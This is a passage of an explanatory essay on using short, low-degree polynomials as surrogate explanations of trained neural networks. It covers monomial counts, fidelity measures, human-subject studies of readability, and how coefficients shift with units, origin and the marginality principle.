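# Low-order sparse polynomials as explanations of neural networks

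## What a low-order sparse polynomial explanation is

A low-order sparse polynomial explanation is a short formula used in place of a trained neural network to show how the network's inputs affect its output. An example is 4x1 − 3x2x3, where x1, x2 and x3 are three of the inputs. The output rises by four units for each unit increase in x1, while x2 and x3 affect it only through their product. "Low-order" means that each term multiplies only a few factors, usually two or three at most, and "sparse" means that the formula has few terms.

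### The network and its surrogate

Most work on such formulas concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021, *NN2Poly*). A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases. They stay fixed afterwards, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same inputs.

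A neural network's function is hard to understand even when every number in it is known. *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks* (Marton, Lüdtke and Bartelt, 2022) used very small networks, the smallest of which had five inputs and a single hidden layer of 25 ReLU neurons. Even that network has 176 weights and biases, and changing one input can change the outputs of all 25 neurons.

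A surrogate is a simpler function, g, that stands in for the network's function, f, in order to explain it. It should have far fewer parameters than the network and give nearly the same outputs. The comparison is with the network and not with the truth: if the network has learned something false about the world, a good surrogate reproduces the mistake. The authors of *nn2poly* (2024), a software package that converts networks into polynomials, compare the polynomial's predictions only with the network's for this reason. (Engineers use the word differently. As Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out, an engineer's surrogate is a fast imitation of a slow simulation, and it may be as opaque as the thing it imitates.)

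A global surrogate approximates the network over the whole range of inputs, while a local one approximates it only around the input being explained. The best-known local method is LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) notes that local surrogates are easier to fit, because a simple function can follow a complicated one closely over a small region. If a network computes x², for example, the line 2x − 1 approximates it well near x = 1, giving 1.2 at x = 1.1, where the true value is 1.21. Near x = −1 the right line is −2x − 1, which has the opposite slope. Each line is accurate near its own point, but describing the whole network requires the term x². Sparse polynomials usually serve as global surrogates, with one formula for the entire network.

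### The parts of a polynomial

The polynomial 4x1 − 3x2x3 + 2x1³ is a sum of three monomials, or terms. Each term is a product of variables raised to whole-number powers, multiplied by a number called its coefficient.

| Monomial | Coefficient | Degree | Interaction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| x2x3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| x1³ | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The degree of a monomial is the sum of its exponents, and the degree of a polynomial is that of its highest-degree term, here 3. The interaction order of a monomial is the number of different variables in it. The term x1³ has degree 3 but interaction order 1, because it makes the response to x1 nonlinear without involving another variable. The term x2x3 has degree 2 and interaction order 2, and it makes the effect of x2 depend on the value of x3. Limiting the degree to 2 would therefore remove x1³ and keep x2x3, while excluding interactions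 would remove x2x3 and keep x1³. A cap on degree also caps the interaction order, because each variable in a monomial adds at least 1 to its degree, but a cap on interaction order does not limit the degree.

Many authors use "order" to mean degree. Morala and colleagues, for instance, call x1²x2x4 a monomial of order 4, which is its degree, though its interaction order is 3.

Sparsity is the number of monomials with a non-zero coefficient, which is 3 in the example. The term is slightly confusing, because a sparse polynomial is one with low sparsity.

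Fidelity is the closeness of the surrogate's outputs to the network's. Measuring it requires a choice of inputs at which to compare the two, the reference distribution. Suppose that a network happens to compute exactly 4x1 − 3x2x3 + 2x1³, and that somebody explains it with the shorter formula 4x1 − 3x2x3. The error at any input is then 2x1³. Let each input vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. The mean absolute error, which is the measure that Marton and colleagues use, comes to 0.5. That figure is in the units of the output, so it means little until one knows how much the output varies. The measure R² builds this in:

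R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the surrogate) / (variance of the network's output)

Here the mean squared error is about 0.57 and the variance is about 10.1, so R² is about 0.94, which means the surrogate reproduces about 94% of the variance.

If the inputs instead range from −2 to 2, the mean absolute error rises to 4 and R² falls to about 0.71, although neither the network nor the formula has changed. This happens because the cubic term is negligible near zero but grows quickly further out. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete without its reference distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes a reference distribution in its general definition of an explanation. It treats explanations as surrogates that answer queries about a system, and averages their error over a stated distribution of queries.

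### How many monomials there are

How long can a polynomial of low degree be? The answer comes from counting the monomials available to it. A monomial in n variables with degree at most d amounts to a way of handing out d factors among the n variables, with one extra box for factors that go unused. Write the factors as d dots in a row and separate the n + 1 boxes with n strokes. For two variables and degree 3, the row •• / • / stands for x1²x2, and the row • / / •• stands for x1 alone, with two factors unused. Each monomial corresponds to exactly one row. To write a row is to choose which d of the n + d positions hold dots, so the number of monomials is

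C(n + d, d) = (n + d)! / (n! d!)

For two variables and monomials up to degree 3, this gives ten monomials: 1, x1, x2, x1², x1x2, x2², x1³, x1²x2, x1x2² and x2³. Morala and colleagues get the same totals by counting the monomials of each degree separately. With ten variables, there is one constant, 10 monomials of degree 1, 55 of degree 2 and 220 of degree 3, which makes 286 in total.

| Variables (n) | Maximum degree (d) | Formula | Possible monomials |
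|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | C(5, 3) | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | C(13, 3) | 286 |
| 784 | 2 | C(786, 2) | 308,505 |
| 784 | 3 | C(787, 3) | 80,931,145 |

784 is the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image, which is small by practical standards. Of the 80.9 million monomials in a cubic polynomial on such an image, about 80.0 million are three-way interactions, meaning products of three different pixels.

The format needs a limit on the number of terms as well as on degree, because a low-degree polynomial can still have many terms, and without a limit on degree a single monomial could multiply forty variables together. *Approximating the universal thermal climate index using sparse regression with orthogonal polynomials* (2025), which fits polynomials to an index of thermal comfort, controls degree and the number of terms separately. The maximum degree determines the candidate terms, and the strength of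 a penalty on complexity determines how many of them remain. The number of coefficients in that study passes 1,800 by degree 12. *Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data* (2025), by definition, admits only functions with at most r non-zero terms.

Marton and colleagues let the user set both the degree and the number of terms. They keep the number of terms small so that a person can inspect the formula and so that it is less likely to overfit, that is, to fit accidents of the sample. Their experiments used 5, 10 and 15 terms for networks with 5, 10 and 15 inputs. They concede that there is no general agreement on what makes a representation interpretable. These numbers are therefore working choices, and nobody has shown that a formula becomes unreadable beyond a particular length.

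Making a polynomial sparse requires choosing which terms to keep. There are roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick ten monomials out of 286, far too many to try one by one. With hundreds of inputs, even the full list of monomials becomes unmanageable. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses polynomial degree to measure how simple a network's function is. It calls the general multivariate approximation intractable in high dimensions and instead studies the network along one-dimensional paths through the data.

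### Where the format comes from

The practice of interpreting coefficients comes from linear regression. An analyst fits b0 + b1x1 + … + bnxn to data and interprets b1 as the change in the outcome per unit of x1, with the other variables held fixed. The analyst can add powers and products of the variables as extra columns without changing the fitting procedure, because the formula is still linear in its coefficients.

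Industrial statisticians turned this into a way of exploring unknown functions. Box and Wilson began the work in 1951 to improve chemical manufacturing. In *Multi-Factor Experimental Designs for Exploring Response Surfaces*, Box and Hunter (1957) assumed only that a polynomial of degree d adequately represents the relation between the factors and the response within a limited region of interest. They asked which experiments to run so that the data would determine all the coefficients. A polynomial of degree 2 in five factors has 21 coefficients, so the experimenter needs at least 21 different settings. Such an experimenter has a handful of factors, sets each of them at will and stays inside a region small enough for the polynomial to fit. Someone explaining a network trained on existing data may have none of these advantages.

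Gabor in 1961 and Ivakhnenko in 1971 applied polynomials to prediction more generally, but the number of terms soon became an obstacle. In *Iterative Construction of Sparse Polynomial Approximations*, Sanger, Sutton and Matheus observed that the set of monomials can be prohibitively large even at very low order. They proposed adding product terms one at a time, using a test that predicts which variables will be useful in later products. They generated 200 samples from 2 + 3x1x2 + 4x3x4x5 and added four irrelevant variables, and the algorithm recovered the polynomial exactly. To reach x3x4x5, it first had to add x4x5, which barely reduced the error, and then build on it at the next step. On a real task, predicting a pixel from ten neighbouring pixels, the algorithm produced a polynomial of 55 terms, which is few compared with the number possible but too many for a person to take in as easily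 as the first formula.

These polynomials modelled data directly, with no network to explain. Work connecting polynomials to networks dates from the same years. Chen and Manry (1991), in *Basis vector analyses of back-propagation neural networks*, expressed a network's output as a polynomial function and gave an algorithm for pruning the useless components. They developed the idea for the MLP in *Conventional modeling of the multilayer perceptron using polynomial basis functions* (1993). Rohani, Chen and Manry (1992), in *Neural subnet design by direct polynomial mapping*, did the reverse, designing networks to implement a given polynomial approximation. Much of this early work was about what networks can represent. Using the polynomial as an explanation is more prominent in recent work. For example, the *nn2poly* package plots the ten largest coefficients as a ranking. Belrose and Rigg (2025),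 in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for linear and quadratic approximations of an MLP.

Neural networks can also be explained with feature scores, decision trees or generalised additive models. Feature scores, such as SHAP values, give each input one number for its contribution to a single prediction, but they don't provide a formula that can be evaluated at other inputs. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression that estimates these scores. A decision tree replaces the network with a sequence of tests, so it approximates a smooth slope with a series of steps. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) builds such trees by querying the network. A generalised additive model sums a free-form curve for each variable, which can fit any bend in a single variable but leaves out interactions unless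 the analyst adds them. *SAILS* (2026) fits such models to a black box's local effects to recover the shape of pairwise interactions.

### The claim

The advantage of a polynomial over these alternatives is that it combines single variables and interactions in one formula, with a coefficient for each. Marton and colleagues, who trained one network to translate another's weights into a polynomial, write that low-order polynomials let a person read the influence of variables and their interactions "directly from the corresponding coefficients".

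One of their own results shows what such a reading involves. For a network with five inputs, which they number from zero, the method produced

−0.0749x0x1x4 + 0.5084x1x2 − 0.2185x1x4 − 0.432x2x4² + 0.0939x3²x4

with a mean absolute error of 0.0068 on inputs between 0 and 1. The close fit owes something to the set-up, since the network had learned from data that a random five-term cubic generated, and a five-term cubic was therefore the right shape for the answer. Within the formula, the product x1x2 has the largest coefficient, and it is positive. The influence of x1 itself is harder to find. The variable occurs in three of the five terms and never alone, so a reader has to assemble its effect from three coefficients and the current values of x0, x2 and x4.

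## Why a short polynomial is considered readable

The claim that a person can read a network's behaviour from the coefficients of a short polynomial depends on four premises:

1. A person can hold a few terms in mind at once.
2. The output is the sum of the terms, so a reader can examine each term alone.
3. Each coefficient gives the influence of its variable, or of its combination of variables.
4. The polynomial stands for the network, so whatever a reader learns about the formula is also true of the network.

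If all four premises hold, someone who has read 4x1 − 3x2x3 knows how the network responds to its inputs. Premises 1 and 2 are about a person and a formula, so one can test them without a network. Later sections test premises 3 and 4, which need more preparation.

### Simulatability and decomposability

"Readable" can mean that a person can work out the formula's output, or that each part of the formula makes sense. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls the first property simulatability and the second decomposability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as simulatable if a person who has the inputs can reproduce the output within a reasonable time and margin of error. A model is decomposable if its inputs, parameters and calculation steps each have an intuitive explanation.

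The polynomial 4x1 − 3x2x3 does well on both simulatability and decomposability. At x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3, most people can work out 8 − 9 = −1 in their heads, and each of the two terms has a plain description. Authors tend to claim one property or the other. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists short symbolic expressions under simulatability and generalised additive models under decomposability. Marton and colleagues claim that polynomials are interpretable "on a modular level", which *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates with decomposability.

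A formula can be simulatable or decomposable without being both. For example, each part of a linear formula in 500 variables can be understood, but nobody can compute the whole formula in their head. Lipton points out that linear models lose simulatability when they have very many features, and lose decomposability when the features are heavily engineered.

A monomial is an engineered feature, and whether a reader can interpret its coefficient depends on what the variables represent. If x1 is a speed and x3 a mass, then x1²x3 is twice the kinetic energy, and a physicist knows what its coefficient means. If x1 is a person's age and x3 their income, the same monomial has no familiar meaning. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts a model as decomposable only if every input is readily interpretable. For a polynomial with interactions, the products of inputs must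 be readily interpretable too.

### Why researchers count terms

Measuring simulatability requires an experiment with people, whereas terms are easy to count, and an algorithm can limit their number while it fits the formula. Because interpretability has no agreed definition, Marton and colleagues use complexity as a proxy for it, as Ribeiro and colleagues did earlier for LIME.

Psychology gives some support to the idea that short polynomials are readable. Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that an item can be a whole chunk of material. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The term 0.2182x2x13x14 could count as one item or as four (a number and three variables), probably depending on whether the reader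 already has a concept for the product. So Miller's estimate does not imply a limit of seven terms.

Length is a good proxy for readability at the extremes. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* agrees with Lipton that how simple a model must be depends on its user, but that this ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude in model size. Nobody can take in a polynomial of 10,000 terms. Readability is less certain for formulas of perhaps five to fifty terms, and the published examples tend to fall in that range.

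Marton and colleagues expect a surrogate to have fewer parameters and fewer *interdependencies* than the network. The number of terms is a proxy for only the first of these, since it does not reflect how many terms share variables.

### A polynomial with fifteen terms

The largest example that Marton and colleagues print shows how much this matters. The network has 15 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, which makes 1,276 weights and biases, and their method turned it into this polynomial:

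0.0722x0³ + 0.6574x0x2x8 + 0.0555x0x7x13 + 0.0764x0x10 + 0.1436x1²x3 − 0.0359x2x3 − 0.1764x2x9x13 + 0.2182x2x13x14 + 0.5176x3²x11 + 0.0369x4 + 0.1653x6x7x12 − 0.0552x6x12x14 + 0.2252x7x8x9 + 0.2166x9x10x14 + 0.1979x9x11x14

Fifteen coefficients are a great improvement on 1,276 parameters, but calculating one output of the polynomial by hand still takes 41 multiplications and 14 additions or subtractions. That is nearly twice as many steps as a linear formula with fifteen terms, which takes 15 multiplications and the same number of additions or subtractions.

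A person who wants an explanation more often wants to know what happens when one input changes. Suppose that x2 goes up a little. It occurs in four terms, and collecting them gives the change in output per unit of x2:

0.6574x0x8 − 0.0359x3 − 0.1764x9x13 + 0.2182x13x14

The slope of the output with respect to x2 depends on six other variables. With all of them at 0.5, the slope is about 0.16. The networks were trained and tested on inputs between 0 and 1, and within that range the slope varies from −0.21 to 0.88. A reader who doesn't know the other inputs therefore can't tell whether raising x2 raises or lowers the output.

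Doing the same for every variable gives the following, for inputs between 0 and 1:

| Effect of raising the variable | Variables |
|---|---|
| None | x5 |
| A rise of fixed size per unit | x4 |
| Never a fall, but the size varies | x0, x1, x7, x8, x10, x11 |
| A rise or a fall, depending on other inputs | x2, x3, x6, x9, x12, x13, x14 |

Even this depends on the inputs never being negative. Analysts often rescale variables to have a mean of zero, which makes many values negative. If the formula applied to such inputs, x4 would be the only variable in it whose effect had a predictable direction. Its coefficient is 0.0369, so moving x4 across its whole range from 0 to 1 changes the output by less than a fifth of the formula's mean absolute error of 0.1971.

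This complicates premise 2. Because the terms are added together, a reader who has computed an output can divide it exactly among them. With every input at 0.5, the output is about 0.31, of which 0.6574x0x2x8 contributes about 0.08. But a reader who wants to predict how the output will change cannot vary one term while holding the rest fixed, because the terms share variables. The sum can be separated only into groups that have no variables in common with one another. In 4x1 − 3x2x3, each term is its own group. The fifteen-term polynomial has only two groups. One is 0.0369x4, and the other contains the remaining fourteen terms, which link thirteen variables.

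Premise 2 is therefore true for accounting but mostly false for prediction, except where the terms do not overlap. The number of terms does not show whether they overlap.

### Experiments with readers

Premise 1 is a claim about people, and several groups have tested people on formulas or on similar explanations. The best evidence on visible coefficients comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, who ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The task was to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. One version of the model was

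price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

which is a polynomial of degree 1 with two terms and a constant. A second version used eight features. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the prediction. Everybody saw the same apartments, with all eight of their features, and the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people, including a control group with no model, studied ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model first guessed the model's prediction, which directly tests simulatability. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed most accurately, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). People who saw all eight coefficients guessed least accurately, even compared with those who saw no coefficients.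 The second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices, gave the same result.

This supports premise 1 for two terms and counts against it for eight, at least for laypeople estimating by eye. The experiments did not cover the numbers in between. The authors also warn that the eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which may have confused people for reasons unrelated to length. (The next section explains how such signs arise.)

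The results on error detection were less expected. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model priced it much too high, at $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. Their fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients disappeared when the researchers told participants in a message that the apartment was unusual. The third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, showed no such disadvantage.

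Visible coefficients can still help people find mistakes. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms. They were experts examining the formula itself, while the participants were laypeople estimating a price. Sparse polynomials are perhaps more often meant for experts examining the formula.

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity took people the most effort to understand. Their explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of fictional aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The study recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. Each extra rule added about one second to the response time, and each new concept the rules introduced added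 about six. Repeating a variable across rules made no reliable difference. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, but people were slower and less accurate when asked whether a change to one input would alter the outcome than when asked for the outcome itself.

It is unclear how well the findings on decision sets apply to polynomials. An unfamiliar product such as age squared times income seems more like a new concept than an extra line, which would make it hard to understand. A reader of a decision set can also look for the rule that applies and ignore the others, whereas every term of a polynomial contributes to every output. Repeated variables caused no difficulty in the rules, but they are the reason the effect of x2 was so hard to predict in the fifteen-term formula.

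Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 participants a similar pair of tasks with decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. For the regressions, a worksheet told participants to multiply each input by its coefficient, add the results and convert the total into a yes or no. They then had to say what the answer would be if one input changed. Participants took longer and made more mistakes when a model needed more operations. The fifteen-term polynomial needs more operations than a linear formula with the same number of terms, so this suggests that the number of operations is a better proxy for readability than the number of terms.

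Virgolin and colleagues come closest to testing equations in general. They generated 1,000 random formulas from sums, products, quotients, powers, roots, sines and cosines, and put multiple-choice questions about them to 334 people. Half of the questions tested simulatability, for instance by asking for the output at given inputs. The other half tested decomposability, for instance by asking whether the output stays bounded as one variable moves through an interval. The researchers multiplied the proportion of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the result, in per cent:

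score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (size) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations nested in one another)

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Adding a variable to a formula, along with the plus or times sign that attaches it, lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping part of the formula in a sine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine is directly inside another such function. Polynomials avoid these larger penalties because they need only addition and multiplication. But the model is rough, with an R² of about 0.5. It also treats plus and times signs alike, so it cannot show whether x2x3 is harder to understand than x2 + x3.

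*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) tested explanations that included interaction terms. Its classifiers are themselves polynomials, so they need no surrogate. Participants saw explanations of how a model had classified pictures of birds, then had to infer from new explanations alone which of two species it had chosen. Each experiment had 150 participants, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People were right 71% of the time with polynomial explanations of seven terms, about three of which were pairwise interactions, compared with 67% for a purely linear model and 65% for LIME explanations of a neural network. Accuracy was highest at seven terms and fell with longer explanations.

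This is the most encouraging result for interactions, though the margin over the linear model is small (p = 0.038, one-sided). However, participants saw how much each term contributed to the classification of a particular bird, with the multiplication already done, so they did not have to read a polynomial. The task relies on the part of premise 2 that holds, which is that a known output can be divided among its terms. Participants did not have to predict what would happen if one attribute of the bird changed.

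The argument depends on people being able to predict the effect of a change from an equation with interaction terms, but none of these five studies tests this ability on its own. They show that people manage two linear terms well, that eight can overwhelm them, and that questions about changes are harder than questions about outputs. Interaction terms make questions about changes harder still, so there is little reason to expect readers to do better with a polynomial than with a linear formula of the same length.

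### Letting readers choose

Both proposals for using polynomials let users choose how complex the polynomial may be, so nobody needs to set one limit for everyone. Marton and colleagues argue that their method can always deliver an explanation of reasonable complexity because the user sets the degree and the number of terms. Dubey and colleagues describe the degree as a scale on which practitioners choose their own compromise between interpretability and performance.

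A statistician with a calculator and an hour to spare can use a formula that would be too hard for a loan applicant, and a method with adjustable length can serve both. The degree setting helps more than the number of terms. If a polynomial has degree 2, the slope in any one variable is at most a linear formula in the inputs, such as 0.5 − 0.2x3 + 0.1x7. At degree 3 the slope can contain products and squares, as it did for x2 above. Lowering the degree by one makes every question about the effect of changing an input simpler, while removing a few terms may leave the rest interacting as much as before. Neither setting limits how many terms share a variable.

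The reader may not be the person who chooses the polynomial's length, though. The network that Marton and colleagues use to generate the polynomials outputs a fixed number of terms. Changing that number requires retraining the network, and they used 45,000 example networks for each setting. In practice, whoever trains the system chooses the length before any reader has seen a formula.

Dubey and colleagues chose degree 2, but their formula was also long. They describe each bird by 278 attributes, which form 38,503 possible pairwise interactions. They report that 6% of these are enough for competitive accuracy, but that is still roughly 2,300 interactions. Participants in their study could cope because they saw only the seven most important terms for each picture.

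The accuracy lost by choosing a simple formula also varies between datasets. On the bird pictures, a linear classifier had an accuracy of 0.745 and a pairwise polynomial 0.779, slightly better than a neural network's 0.768. On CoverType, a dataset with 54 features, the linear classifier had an accuracy of 0.725, the pairwise polynomial 0.773 and a cubic one 0.807, all well below the neural network's 0.969. These models learned directly from data, but a surrogate has the same problem, because a shorter formula leaves out more of the network's function when that function is complicated.

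A shorter formula can sometimes match the network more closely than a longer one. For the same fifteen-input network, Marton and colleagues also tried symbolic regression, which searches for formulas by repeatedly altering and selecting candidates. It returned x3x8 + x1x5x7x11 + x1x5x7x14, which has three terms and a mean absolute error of 0.1498, compared with fifteen terms and an error of 0.1971 for the earlier formula. Most readers would prefer the shorter formula, but x5 appears in two of its three terms and in none of the longer formula's fifteen. A reader would therefore conclude that x5 matters a good deal from the shorter formula and not at all from the longer one.

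## What the coefficient of a single variable means

Premise 3, that each coefficient gives the influence of its variable, is exactly true of a linear polynomial. In the two-feature apartment model from the previous section, one more bathroom adds $350,000 to the price of an apartment of any size, because only one term contains the number of bathrooms.

Even here, the coefficient describes a change with the other variables held fixed, which can produce signs that look wrong, such as the negative weight that the eight-feature version of the model gave to the total number of rooms. Apartments with more rooms usually cost more, but an apartment with more rooms and the same floor area has smaller rooms, and a model may reasonably price it lower. (Inputs that rise and fall together cause further trouble, which a later section covers.)

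Even in a linear polynomial, the coefficients depend on the variables' units of measurement. If a polynomial contains powers or products, its coefficients also depend on where each variable has its zero, and terms with large coefficients can cancel one another.

### Units

The size of a coefficient depends on the variable's unit. If x1 is a length in metres with a coefficient of 4, expressing the length in centimetres changes the coefficient to 0.04 but leaves the function the same. The coefficients in the apartment model, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, are in different units, so their ratio of 350 to 1 does not show which variable matters more. If apartments typically differ by one bathroom and by 500 square feet, the typical price differences are $350,000 for bathrooms and $500,000 for floor area, so floor area matters more despite its smaller coefficient.

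A change of units affects the coefficients of higher powers more. Converting x from metres to centimetres divides the coefficient of x by 100, that of x² by 10,000 and that of x³ by a million. Ranking coefficients by size therefore makes sense only after the analyst has put the variables on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation.

The relative sizes of the coefficients also depend on which common scale is chosen. *nn2poly* rescales every variable to run from −1 to 1 before ranking the coefficients. In one demonstration, a network learns from 500 points that follow 2 − 2x1 + 5x2x3 + 3x4 with a little noise, and the inputs have a standard normal distribution. A sample of that size runs from about −3 to 3, so the rescaling divides each input by about 3. This triples the coefficient of x4 and multiplies that of x2x3 by nine. (Rescaling the output divides both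 by the same number.) The interaction's coefficient therefore goes from 1.7 times that of x4 to five times, although its typical contribution to the output is still only 1.7 times as large. *nn2poly* cautions that higher-order terms need larger coefficients to matter on this scale, because a product of numbers smaller than 1 is smaller still.

### Where zero is

Consider the polynomial

2 + 3x1 + x2 − 2x1x2

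A reader who trusts premise 3 would conclude that x1 raises the output by 3 per unit. Now measure x2 from a different zero, by writing x2 = z2 + 4. Substituting and collecting terms gives

6 − 5x1 + z2 − 2x1z2

and the same reader would conclude that x1 lowers the output by 5 per unit. The two formulas are the same function. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 5, for example, where z2 = 1, both give 0.

The slope of the output with respect to x1 is 3 − 2x2. It equals 3 where x2 is 0, and −5 where x2 is 4. In any polynomial, the coefficient of a variable on its own is the slope in that variable at the point where all the variables are zero. Whether that point is relevant depends on the data, since zero may be a typical value or an impossible one, such as an age of zero in a study of adults.

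*nn2poly* rescales each variable so that zero is the middle of its range. One of its examples is a network that assigns penguins to three species from four body measurements. For the Adelie species, bill length has the largest coefficient, and it is negative, so the paper concludes that Adelies generally have short bills. Strictly, the coefficient is the slope of the Adelie score with respect to bill length, for a penguin halfway between the extremes on all four measurements. The network computes a score for each species and converts the three scores into probabilities with a function that depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same multiple of bill length to all three scores would therefore change the bill-length coefficient for every species but not the probabilities.

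If a polynomial contains the square of a variable, that variable's coefficient depends on where the variable is measured from, even if no other variable is involved. Hao and Zhang (2014), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, discuss a function that contains (x1 − 0.5)². This expands to x1² − x1 + 0.25, so x1 has a coefficient of −1. The coefficient is 0 if x1 is measured from 0.5, and 1 if it is measured from 1. A reader could therefore conclude that x1 has a negative effect, no effect or a positive effect, depending on the origin. Hao and Zhang count a variable as important if it occurs in any term with a non-zero coefficient, because a change of origin can't alter this. They define the sign of its effect only after centring every variable, which means shifting it to have a mean of zero.

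### Which coefficients survive a shift

To see what a change of origin does in general, write each variable as xj = zj + cj, where cj is the size of the shift. The monomial x1²x2 then becomes

(z1 + c1)²(z2 + c2) = z1²z2 + c2z1² + 2c1z1z2 + 2c1c2z1 + c1²z2 + c1²c2

The first term on the right is the old monomial with its old coefficient. Every other term has a lower degree and divides the old monomial. The same is true of any monomial, because each term in the expansion takes either zj or cj from each bracket, and taking a cj lowers the degree.

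A shift therefore adds only to the coefficients of lower terms, so the coefficients of the highest-degree terms stay the same. Each monomial that a lower term divides adds some amount to that term's coefficient. These amounts cannot cancel for every shift, because they depend on the shifts in different ways (one might be proportional to c2 and another to c1c2). So a coefficient stays the same under all shifts only if its monomial divides no other monomial in the polynomial. In 4x1 − 3x2x3, the 4 stays the same because x1 does not divide x2x3. In 2 + 3x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, only the −2 stays the same.

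The number of terms, and therefore the sparsity of a polynomial, also depends on the choice of origin. Substituting x2 = z2 + 1 and x3 = z3 + 1 turns the two-term polynomial 4x1 − 3x2x3 into 4x1 − 3z2z3 − 3z2 − 3z3 − 3, which has five terms.

### The marginality principle

A general quadratic in two variables is still a general quadratic after either variable is shifted, so the best-fitting one is the same function wherever zero is. This no longer holds if the analyst leaves out a lower-order term. Suppose the formula has a constant, an x1 term and an x1x2 term, but no x2 term. Shifting x1 creates an x2 term, which the formula does not allow, so the best-fitting function depends on where x1 is zero. Changing a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit could therefore make such a formula fit better or worse.

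The marginality principle avoids this by requiring a polynomial that contains a term to also contain every lower term that divides it. Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, set out the idea for data classified by categories, and called models with an interaction but no marginal effects "of no practical interest". Nelder (2000), in *Functional marginality and response-surface fitting*, applied it to polynomials. In two data sets where selection procedures had chosen polynomials with lower terms missing, he found that adding the missing terms improved the fit. Adding terms never worsens a polynomial's fit to the data it was estimated from, so the stronger argument for the principle is that it stops the fit from depending on the origin. Hao and Zhang call this requirement the invariance principle and trace it to Peixoto.

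Sources disagree about how strictly to apply the principle. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) calls it "not a strict rule" but usually the better choice. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026) follows it throughout, but notes that whether it applies depends on the type of model, since a decision tree has no explicit interaction terms. A reply on a mailing list for R users, *lm -- significance of x coefficient when I(x^2) is used*, advises against dropping x merely because its coefficient is statistically insignificant when x² is present, and adds that the principle has caused "endless, heated and ultimately futile debates". A clear exception is the area of a rectangle, which is length times width. A length of zero really means no length, so the formula needs no separate terms for length and width.

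Surrogate polynomials need many more terms to satisfy marginality. The five-term polynomial that Marton and colleagues obtained for a network with five inputs would need 17 terms, counting the constant, and their fifteen-term polynomial would need 58. Marton and colleagues do not impose the principle, and they generate training data from polynomials whose monomials are drawn at random. Premises 1 and 3 conflict because a formula short enough to hold in mind will usually be short for only one choice of origin.

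The origin can also affect which terms an algorithm selects. In the *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al*, Turlach tested least angle regression (LARS), which adds terms one at a time according to their correlation with what remains unexplained. His data followed (x1 − 0.5)² + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 plus noise. The inputs were between 0 and 1, and five additional variables were irrelevant. When squares and products were available, LARS always began with the six products of x2, x3, x4 and x5, none of which is in the function. This is probably because x2x3 rises with both x2 and x3, so its correlation with the output is 1.3 times that of x2. If the inputs are measured from 0.5, the correlation between x2x3 and the output is zero.

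Selecting single variables first, then testing products and squares of only the selected variables, leads to a different mistake. Over the range from 0 to 1, x1 has no correlation with the output, because the parabola falls and then rises by the same amount. The first stage therefore excludes x1, so the second never tests x1². Hao and Zhang point out that the example is special, since x1 would be detectable with any constant other than 0.5.

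### Large coefficients that cancel

Bacchetti gives the example of predicting blood pressure from age and age squared, and warns that the two coefficients do not have the usual interpretation. A person's age cannot change while its square stays fixed, so neither coefficient can be interpreted by "holding the other variables constant."

The sizes of such coefficients can mislead too. For a network with a single input, Marton and colleagues obtained

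3.1812x⁴ − 3.1752x³ − 0.0694

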